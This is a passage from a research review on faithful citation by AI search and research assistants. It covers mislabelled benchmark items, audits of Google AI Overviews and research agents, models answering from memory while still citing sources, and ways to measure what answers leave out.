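Seo and colleagues looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four AI models on the examples and used other AI judges to pick out cases where a model had disagreed with the human label but reasoned well. People then inspected the 344 cases the judges had picked out. Of these, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in the other 68. So at least 6.7% of the 1,749 examples were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous.

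Many of the ambiguous cases depended on how much a reader may infer. In one case, the claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the document mentioned "United". A reader who knows that both names refer to the football club Manchester United would accept the claim, but another reader might not. The inspectors agreed on only 52.4% of cases at first.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth of nine checkers and o1 from third to second. MiniCheck had scored highest on the ambiguous cases with their original labels, so its earlier rank came partly from agreeing with disputed labels.

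The cleaning may have favoured general models, because people inspected only cases where a general model disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had helped find the errors, but similar models could still have benefited. They also warn against applying their error rate to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

Expert labels can be unreliable too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on their own research areas. They hid claims with known answers among the others, and most of these hidden claims contained planted errors. Experts working alone got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. They would have scored more than 80% by calling every one unsupported, so they probably made most of their mistakes by missing planted errors.

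The experts then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI agents, one per round, and changed their own verdicts when the agent had the stronger case. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They kept a correct verdict against a wrong agent in 13.3% of cases and gave up a correct verdict to one in 2.8%, so they did not simply defer to the agents. Checking a claim against the whole literature is much harder than checking it against a cited page, so the 60.8% shouldn't be applied to studies like that of Agnoli and colleagues.

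Huang and colleagues also reviewed cases where their own agent disagreed with the labels in existing benchmarks. After this review, the agent's estimated accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, up from 84.6%, and on Factcheck-Bench it was 93.0%, up from 82.0%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise a checker's score, because it never finds cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. Even so, many of the agent's apparent errors seem to have been problems with the labels.

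If 7% of labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores about 93%, and a checker that copies the annotators' mistakes can score higher. Differences of a point or less between checkers therefore mean little. For example, GauntletScore currently ranks first on LLM-AggreFact only because of AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries with just 57 unsupported claims. When Seo and colleagues cleaned a sample, the number of unsupported examples from this dataset fell from 47 to 21.

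| System | Average of 11 datasets | Average without AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 80.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 79.9 |

Labelling mistakes also affect corrected support rates. Agnoli and colleagues based their correction on 100 statements, each judged by only one person. If five of the 16 statements that the judges accepted and HallOumi rejected were really unsupported, HallOumi's sensitivity would be 51/62, its specificity would be 35/38, and the corrected support rate would fall from 56.7% to 52.7%. The published interval accounts for the small sample but not for labelling mistakes.

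## What audits of search and research assistants have found

Audits of deployed AI systems report very different failure rates, even for the same product. Three audits of Google's AI Overviews put the share not supported by the cited sources at 11%, 53% and 56%. The audits used different questions and counted different things.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

The 11% comes from Xu and colleagues. For 40 days from 13 March 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 topic categories and entered each into Google in a browser with no search history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an Overview. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. About half of the searches were about sports and only 0.5% about health, so the sample reflects the news more than people's everyday questions.

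The 98,020 claims got these verdicts:

| Label | Verdict in this report's terms | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Supported | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Supported | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Disputed between sources | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradicted | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Unaddressed | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues call omission the dominant failure, meaning that there were about 2.6 unaddressed claims for every contradicted one. This ratio only compares the two kinds of failure, so their study provides no evidence that incomplete answers are common.

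In the median Overview, the sources supported 93.3% of the claims. Of the 7,491 Overviews with claims and readable sources, 41.9% were fully supported, 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 had no supported claims. The unsupported claims were concentrated in particular Overviews. The average Overview had about 13 claims, and if each claim had an independent 11% chance of not being supported, only about 22% of Overviews of that length would be fully supported, compared with the 41.9% observed overall.

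Support was highest in Health (94.8%, from only 74 Overviews), Politics (93.7%) and Science (91.8%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may be stricter on topics where mistakes can do harm, and that these topics have more authoritative text to draw on. Support was lowest in Climate and Jobs & Education, largely because of the changing pages described earlier. When searches for live information were excluded, support was between 85.9% and 94.8% in every category except Climate.

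Citing credible websites doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a 0-to-1 credibility score that combines expert and crowd ratings, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. They conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent, so better sourcing alone wouldn't fix the 11%.

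Averages by topic suggest that support rates and source credibility may be related. The five topics with the highest support rates also have above-average source credibility, while Jobs & Education and Shopping are below average on both measures. But topics differ in many other ways, so these averages can't show whether citing a more credible source makes a claim more likely to be supported.

Xu and colleagues describe the combined share of contradicted and unaddressed claims, 9.6%, as a ceiling, because changes to the pages inflated it. The true share could still be higher, because their extractor missed some facts and the claims labeled "vague" are doubtful.

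### AI Overviews on health questions

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 much longer questions into Google. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and had a median length of 31 words. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of them. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

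The checker could score only about half of the 24,060 statements in these Overviews. It found 47.1% of the scored statements supported (56.7% after correction). Uncited facts made up a further 20.8% of all statements. Excluding headings and conversational text, about 29% of statements had a citation that the checker confirmed.

In total, 9.4% of Overviews had no citations. The figure was 17.6% for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. The difference was much smaller among short questions (7.5% and 4.3%), so question length probably explains a good part of it.

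This audit can't show whether contradicted or unaddressed claims are more common on health questions, because its checker returned only "supported" or "unsupported".

### AI Overviews on factual questions

Oumi, which developed HallOumi, tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, and a newer checker, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited text supported each sentence. The New York Times published the results in April 2026. The sample was 4,326 searches, according to *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026).

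Oumi ran the test twice, and accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 over that period. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers not fully backed by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully backed fell from about 54% to 40%.

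An answer fails this test if the linked pages leave any detail in it unsupported. If Gemini 3 writes longer answers than Gemini 2, length alone could explain some of the rise in failures.

### Medical chatbots and search over video

SourceCheckup, an audit of medical citations that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, found a similar difference between whole answers and single statements. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, they did not fully support nearly half of the responses, but only about 30% of individual statements had this problem. Xu and colleagues quote the 50% to 90% as a share of statements rather than responses, which makes their own 11% look better than it should.

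Checking an answer against a video it cites can mean watching for minutes or hours. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. They kept 11,943 claims that each cited a single video. Three models then checked each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

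The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the checker and the topic. On general questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 6.0% of claims, Grok 4.1 Fast 6.5% and GPT-5.2 18.7%. GPT-5.2's rate was higher mainly because it was much stricter about exaggeration. It classed 60% of its rejected claims as overstated, and without those its rate would have been about 7.4%, close to the other two.

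The other two checkers mostly rejected claims for details that were not in the video's text, such as exact dates and names. Contradictions made up 4% to 19% of failures, depending on the checker and the topic.

Some of the evidence missing from the text was on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for about 1,000 claims, half of which had failed the text-only check. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, so the text-only check was probably wrong about a quarter of the claims it rejected.

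### Research agents

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, often cite pages that don't support their sentences. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions from two benchmarks. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked, and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the sentence only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A working link to a relevant page is thus weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello mention a similar range, 40% to 80%, from an earlier audit of research agents by Venkit and colleagues (2025).

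Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure if the cited page contradicts the sentence, doesn't address it or leaves the checker uncertain, so their results can't show which of these is most common. Some failures also occur only because each citation is tested separately.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% with two tool calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. The researchers think that the models become overloaded with information. The scoring rule could also explain part of the decline, because a report that draws on more pages probably has more sentences that combine information from several.

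A system that cites more sources doesn't always invent a larger share of them. Rao and colleagues found that Google's Deep Research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 web addresses per question and had apparently invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and had apparently invented 3.5%. Ordinary models with search cited far fewer, but had apparently invented 4.8% on average.

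A report can also fail because the agent loses track of where its information came from. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three systems in which several AI agents cooperate: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the top three open-source systems in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. In each system, some agents search for pages and summarize them, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

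On 20 of the tasks, the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Those that lacked one counted as failures. Hirsch and colleagues took the pages from the systems' own logs, so crawling problems can't explain these low scores.

They then traced each failed sentence back to the agent that had introduced the error. They first checked whether the orchestrator's inputs supported the sentence and whether the orchestrator had carried over the citations. If both were true, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the input, and so on. On a sample of 50 sentences, the automated verdict on the type of error matched the human one 76% of the time.

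In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were hallucinations, meaning content that the agent's inputs didn't fully support. The rest involved content that the inputs supported but that had missing or incomplete citations. The hallucinated share was about 11% for MS-Agent and 95% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model and often attached invented statistics to real sources.

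Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives a rough estimate that 13% of AI-Q's sentences, 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's contained unsupported content. MS-Agent seems to have made up less than AI-Q, though its citations were much worse, partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages.

Agents made more mistakes when they summarized several documents together than when they summarized them one at a time. Single-page summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62%. Hirsch and colleagues also instructed AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, this raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard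 errors were 3 to 4 points.

Most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced, but the study of smoothing by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett shows that newer systems still often overstate their sources.

### Why the figures differ, and which comparisons are fair

| Audit | Questions | Unit counted | Text searched | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | Atomic claim | All cited pages | 11.0% |
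| Same audit | Same | Whole Overview | All cited pages | 58.1% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Cited paragraph or bullet point | Pages attached to it | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |
| Oumi | Factual questions, October 2025 and February 2026 | Whole answer, if correct | Cited passages | 37%, then 56% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Medical, economic and general questions | Claim citing one video | Transcript and other text | 3.7–18.7% |
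| Onweller and colleagues | Research questions, proprietary models | Sentence–citation pair | One cited page | 23–61% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Research tasks, open-source systems | Sentence that needs a citation | Pages it cites | 41–93% |

Xu and colleagues' 11% and Oumi's 56% differ mostly because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58.1% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure. The match is partly luck, because the questions and the text searched were different, and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers.

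Agnoli and colleagues found much less support than Xu and colleagues, and this gap is harder to explain. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and their checker was different. But difficulty seems to account for only a few percentage points, since support in their own results fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, and was 49.9% on short questions. The subject of health doesn't explain the gap either, because it was Xu and colleagues' best-supported topic, though trending health searches may be unusually easy.

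Differences between the checkers probably account for more of the gap. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness lowers the unsupported share to 43.3%. Xu and colleagues' checker, Grok 4.1 Fast, was lenient in the video audit. It accepted 14 claims that one human annotator judged unsupported and rejected six that the annotator judged supported. On the general video questions, GPT-5.2 rejected nearly three times as many claims as Grok did. A difference of that size would raise Xu and colleagues' 11% to about 30%, although their prompt and evidence differed from those in the video audit.

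Both studies treat partial support leniently. Xu and colleagues use a "vague" label, which lowers their unsupported share. Agnoli and colleagues accept paragraphs that are only half supported, which makes their low support rate more surprising.

Only Xu and colleagues accept support from pages cited elsewhere in the Overview. Searching this additional text may explain much of the remaining gap, but neither team measured how often it changes the verdict.

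The date of an audit also matters, because Google keeps changing the system. Oumi's figure rose by 19 points in four months, and the audits by Xu and colleagues and by Agnoli and colleagues were five months apart. But Xu and colleagues began only weeks after Oumi's second round, so the date can't explain much of the difference between their results and Oumi's.

The fairest comparisons are within a single audit, where most of these choices stay the same. These include comparisons of Oumi's two rounds, of the three checkers on the same video claims, of AI-Q before and after the added instruction, and of Xu and colleagues' topics once searches for live information are removed. Onweller and colleagues' ranking of models is reasonably fair because every model got the same questions and scoring, but models that combine more sources in a sentence may lose points for it.

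The table doesn't show that AI Overviews are several times more reliable than research agents, because Onweller and colleagues test each citation alone and Hirsch and colleagues count missing citations as failures, while Xu and colleagues do neither. The gap between 11% and 52.9% also doesn't show that Overviews got worse between spring and autumn, or that they are worse on health. Running both procedures on the same saved Overviews and cited pages would show how much of that gap comes from the method. Both teams have published their code and data, which should make this fairly easy.

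## Why unaddressed claims outnumber contradicted ones

When a source fails to support a claim, it usually doesn't address the claim at all. In the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, unaddressed claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about 2.6 to 1. Part of the reason is that any page covers only a fraction of what one could say about its subject. Models also write partly from what they learned in training. Some claims look unaddressed only because the checker never saw the relevant text.

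### How little a page settles

Suppose a model adds a detail that it didn't get from the cited page. Let *a* be the probability that the page settles the point in question, and *e* the probability that the detail is wrong. The page doesn't address the detail with probability 1 − a. It contradicts the detail only if it settles the point and the detail is wrong, which has probability a × e if the two are independent and the page is right. The ratio of unaddressed to contradicted claims is then

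(1 − a) / (a × e).

As an illustration, take a = 0.5 and e = 0.2. Out of 100 such details:

- 50 are unaddressed;
- 40 are supported, because they are right and the page happens to confirm them;
- 10 are contradicted.

In this example, unaddressed claims outnumber contradicted ones by five to one. The values are invented, but unaddressed claims are more common whenever *a* is below 1 / (1 + *e*). With *e* = 0.2, contradicted claims would be more common only if the page addressed more than five in six of the points the model might add.

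The ratio also depends on how accurate the model is. If *e* falls to 0.1, the ratio doubles to ten to one, although the number of unaddressed details stays at 50. If *e* is 0.9, roughly the share of additions that Maynez and colleagues found to be wrong in the summarizers of 2020, the ratio is about 1.1. So a high ratio can indicate an accurate model.

Some of the unaddressed details are false too. If the error rate is the same for details the page addresses and those it doesn't, ten of the 50 unaddressed details are false, as many as the page contradicts. A check that looked only for contradictions would therefore miss half of the false details.

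The formula leaves out claims the model gets wrong by misreading the page, and the page contradicts most of these. If the model also misread the page nine times, there would be 50 unaddressed claims and 19 contradicted ones, which is the ratio of 2.6 to one that Xu and colleagues observed. But a = 0.66 with no misreadings gives the same ratio, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how often models misread their sources.

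A single source should confirm or contradict fewer claims than the eight or so pages behind a typical Overview, so the ratio of unaddressed to contradicted claims should be higher when each claim has only one source. The audit of video citations by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello fits this. For every contradicted claim, the three checkers found between 3.4 and 5.5 claims with details missing from the video's text on general questions, and between 7 and 11 on medical questions. But the two audits differ in many other ways, so this is only weak confirmation.

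### Answering from memory

Models can answer many questions without sources. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, without search results, a DeepSeek model gave exactly the right answer to 37% of 3,869 benchmark questions for search agents, and Qwen3-32B did so for 19%. But a model that knows an answer may still take it from a source when given one.

To find out which it does, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, altered the pages. Their test has four steps:

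1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. The program replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question again.

The model used the passages if it now gives the false number, and answered from memory if it repeats the original. For example, when the program changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, one model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for it. When the program changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the model wrote 1967.

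Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, all with 15 billion parameters or fewer. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Larger Qwen models generally had higher shares, but the Llama model had the highest, though it was about half the size of the largest Qwen model.

The share also depends on how implausible the false date is:

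| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B: from memory | Qwen2.5 14B: from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to ignore a passage that dates a film to the wrong century, so the smallest change to the date probably gives the best estimate of how often models answer from memory in ordinary use. The largest model sometimes gave the false date and added that it looked wrong, and Abbas and colleagues count those answers as coming from the passages. They discarded about a fifth of the cases because the second answer contained neither date.

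An earlier version of the test replaced the numbers in the passages but not in their titles. A model could then read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and seem to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the share for the 7B model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test only covers numbers that were in the original passages, so these figures don't estimate how many claims are unaddressed. An ordinary audit would have counted nearly all of these claims as supported, like the 40 details in the illustration that are right and that the page happens to confirm. A support rate therefore overstates how much of an answer came from its sources. Memory must play a much larger part when the passages don't contain a detail, because the model can't have copied it.

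Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also suspect that Gemini added exact dates and names from memory. They found that claims were more likely to fail if they shared few nouns with the video's text or differed from it in meaning. This is weaker evidence than the altered passages, because an unsupported claim would tend to differ from the video's text in these ways wherever it came from.

### Citations added to fit

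*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates correct citations from faithful ones, a distinction that later studies have built on. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the document also helped cause the model to write the statement. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training alone and then cites a document that supports this, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model instead cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful, and the claim is unaddressed.

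Some systems are designed to write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model that writes its answers with the documents in its input. They took short phrases that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

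The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, though the abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The experiment shows that a few matching words can be enough for the model to cite a document, but it doesn't show that the answers came from memory.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the cause of missing citations. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with one that didn't, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document named the same thing as the question, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected.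 Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right, so citing and answering are at least partly separate processes in this model.

This could explain many unaddressed claims. A page that names the right subject often lacks the particular detail, so a model that chooses citations by subject will attach relevant pages to claims they don't address. But Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one-sentence documents, and larger systems may choose citations more carefully.

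Readers can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the model's memory. In the four largest models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

### Why entailment checkers couldn't tell the difference

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether small natural language inference models, used as checkers, could tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They measured how often a checker gave a claim from memory a lower support score than a claim from the passages. A perfect checker would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. Four checkers, each tested on all six models' answers, averaged 0.53.

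One explanation for why unaddressed claims outnumber contradicted ones is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it remembers. This explanation is a good one for ordinary answers. If the model remembers 1977 and the page also gives 1977, the claim matches the page whether or not the model used it, so comparing the two texts can't show whether it did.

But it doesn't explain this experiment's result. The program had removed the original number from the passages, so the passages contradicted the claims from memory and supported most of the others. A good checker should have easily separated the claims from memory from the rest. For the 7B model, the main checker instead gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.33 compared with 0.21. The experiment therefore mainly shows that these small checkers missed a changed number. A stronger checker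 might have done well on the altered passages, but it still couldn't tell whether a claim came from the page or the model's memory when the two agree.

The most successful methods measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number, instead of examining the text. They averaged 0.79, which still wasn't accurate enough to be useful, because on every model fewer than half of the flagged claims came from memory. The main difficulty is that these methods detect numbers the model has memorized, whether or not it used them. The 7B model could give the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of those it gave the number from the altered passage.

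### Missing text and uncited sources

In a rough test using Xu and colleagues' data, the social media and video pages that the crawler skipped seem to explain only a small part of the imbalance. Of the unaddressed claims, 61.8% were in Overviews that cited at least one such page, compared with 54.7% of the contradicted claims. The remaining Overviews still had about 2.2 unaddressed claims for every contradicted one. Paywalls and pages that changed could still have affected the rest of the imbalance.

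A system may also read sources that it doesn't cite. Xu and colleagues note that AI Overviews draw on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, as well as on web pages. Oumi points out that outsiders can't know exactly what text Gemini receives, which may include sources that Google never shows the user. An auditor who sees only the answer and its citations can't tell whether a claim came from such a source or from the model's memory.

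### Support, use and truth

Whether a source supports a claim, whether the model used the source, and whether the claim is true are separate questions. The table gives four examples. The Shakespeare example comes from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), and the last example assumes that the invented migraine trial reported its result correctly.

| Claim and where it came from | Supported? | Source used? | True? |
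|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany; from memory, and the cited page agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first iPhone came out in 1967; from an altered passage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*; from memory, and the source mentions only *Hamlet* | No | No | Yes |
| The drug cut headaches by 3.1 days a month; a misreading of 2.1 | No | Yes | No |

For a reader checking a claim, whether a source supports the claim matters more than whether the model used the source to write it. A page confirming that Berlin is Germany's capital is equally good evidence if the model found it after writing the claim. But a system that searches for agreement may skip pages that disagree, leaving the reader unaware of them. Whether the model used its sources matters more to developers, because a model that ignores sources when they agree with it may also ignore them when they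 disagree.

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurate and complete Overviews on health questions were and how well their cited pages supported them. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians. The correlation between this score and the share of statements that the cited pages supported was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On short questions it was 0.06. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points).

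Agnoli and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which could all be partly right:

- The cited pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, so that following them closely doesn't make an answer better.
- Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves, although it may have been trained on those same pages.
- Gemini may write the answer first and then look for pages that match.

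Their data can't show which of these explanations is right, so they suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. If the third explanation is right, the matching must be fairly loose, because even after correction the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements. Choosing pages by subject, as in van Dort and Heuss's small model, would produce loose matches like these.

The near-zero correlation may also be weaker evidence about truth than it seems. Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and only 11% for errors, so the score mostly reflects what an Overview left out. Each Overview's support rate is imprecise because it is based on only about four statements and an imperfect checker. Both problems would hide a modest relationship between support and truth. The similar scores of cited and uncited Overviews are hard to interpret too,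 because the uncited ones tended to answer longer and more complex questions.

Accuracy and support can also move in opposite directions, as they did in Oumi's audit when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But for accuracy, Oumi judged only whether the Overview answered the question correctly, not whether its additional details were true. With Gemini 3, the cited text supported only 67% of all claims.

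### Whether a true but unaddressed claim does harm

Some researchers think that a claim the source doesn't address may do little harm if it is true. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), Cao and colleagues (2022) held that such additions can be useful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) makes the related point that if "hallucination" is supposed to mean a false statement, it is a mistake to use the word for a true detail in a correct answer just because a short reference text doesn't include it.

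Commey takes the opposite view. When an answer comes from memory, users can't verify it against the sources, the model's memory may be wrong, and the answer no longer serves the purpose of a cited answer. In another of Commey's examples, a user asks whether a company's business plan includes single sign-on, the retrieved page doesn't mention it, and the model wrongly says the plan includes it. The model does the same thing in the Shakespeare example, but most readers already know who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and few know the features of a particular software plan.

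Commey's solution is to instruct the model to use only the sources and to answer "I don't know" when they don't contain the answer. This makes sense for a company's support assistant, but in a general search engine it would leave the user who asks about *Romeo and Juliet* without an answer.

Commey also suggests detecting answers that come from memory by running the model with and without retrieval and checking whether the answers are identical. This test can mislead, because the 7B model that Abbas and colleagues tested usually gave the number in the passages even when it had memorized the original one.

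Separating the claim from its citation makes the two views easier to reconcile. A true detail can be useful to a reader, but a citation that doesn't support it is misleading, because the reader will expect to find the evidence on that page. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either say so or leave out the citation. That would be enough for the Shakespeare example but not for "taken twice daily", because a wrong dose could harm a patient. In that case, the system should find a source that gives the dosing or leave the claim out.

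## Measuring what an answer leaves out

To find what an answer leaves out, an evaluator needs a list of what it should contain. Writing the list is usually harder than checking the answer against it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer described a test in which 8 of the 185 microphones had problems. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main early test, and most of the lessons about improving the array came from early testing. Someone who didn't know the project probably wouldn't have put that test on the list.

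### Salient but not covered

OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, gives each source sentence a salience score from 0 to 1 and picks out the *K* highest. It then scores those for coverage: 2 if the answer states the same fact, 1 if the answer reflects it indirectly and 0 if the answer doesn't contain it. In symbols,

omissions = {*s* among the *K* most salient source sentences, where coverage(*s*) = 0}.

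*K* is the number of sentences the evaluator is willing to check. For the invented migraine trial, suppose that a patient asks whether to take the drug, and that the source sentences have these (also invented) scores:

| Source sentence | Salience | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 fewer headache days a month than placebo | 0.95 | 1 |
| Six people taking the drug developed liver injury | 0.90 | 0 |
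| The trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine | 0.40 | 2 |

With *K* = 1, the detector misses the liver injuries. With *K* = 2, it checks the size of the effect and the liver injuries, and reports the injuries as omitted. With *K* = 3, it also checks the enrolment figure, which the answer contains, so the result doesn't change.

The size of the effect is a borderline case because the answer includes it but gives 3.1 days instead of 2.1. If the evaluator scored this as 0, the same mistake would count as both a contradicted claim and an omission.

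Salience also depends on the question. If the patient had asked how large the trial was, the enrolment figure would be the most salient fact, and leaving out the liver injuries would be reasonable. The question matters more for AI search than for hospital summaries, because the source pages for a search answer contain far more than any answer should include.

### Ways of setting the list

Evaluators have tried at least six ways of deciding what belongs in an answer.

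| Where the list comes from | What makes an item important | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | An expert thinks a good answer needs it | The expert may not think of everything |
| Nuggets | Someone who has read relevant documents thinks the question calls for it | Facts outside those documents can't get on the list |
| Reference answer | A person doing the same task included it | Another good answer might not include it |
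| Past choices | People writing similar texts usually included such things | The list repeats their oversights |
| Judge model | A model rates it as important | The model may not share experts' priorities |
| Effect on a decision | Leaving it out changes the decision | It may matter for some other reason |

Agnoli and colleagues graded health Overviews using a rubric of physicians' criteria. Reference answers work for benchmarks but seldom for live systems, because nobody would need the model if a person had already written the summary.

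### Nuggets at TREC

A nugget is a short fact that an answer should contain. The best-known nugget scores come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how it works. Several language models extract nuggets from the relevant documents, and the software merges their lists and labels each nugget "vital" or merely "okay". NIST's assessors may then rewrite, split or relabel the nuggets. Finally, an assessor or a model decides whether each answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

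strict vital recall = vital nuggets the answer fully contains / all vital nuggets.

The overview gives five of the nuggets for a question about the place of sport in society, three of them vital. The sample answer fully contained one vital nugget, that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial. It only partly contained the other two, on national pride at international events and on the influence of business. Its strict vital recall on these nuggets is therefore 1/3, but it would be 2/3 if partial matches earned half credit.

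In 2025, when answers were limited to 400 words, the best system scored 0.39 with human assessors making every decision. It had at least one full nugget on 70% of the subtopics, so it touched on most of them but left out most of the vital facts.

The 2026 track allowed 1,024 words. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report the scores of all the participating systems, with GPT-6.1 Sol deciding what each answer contained:

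| List | Questions | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written by people | 17 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nuggets written by people | 25 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Nuggets written by models | The same 25 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

These are shares of vital items. Two of the 25 human-written nugget lists had no vital items, which capped the possible score at 0.92.

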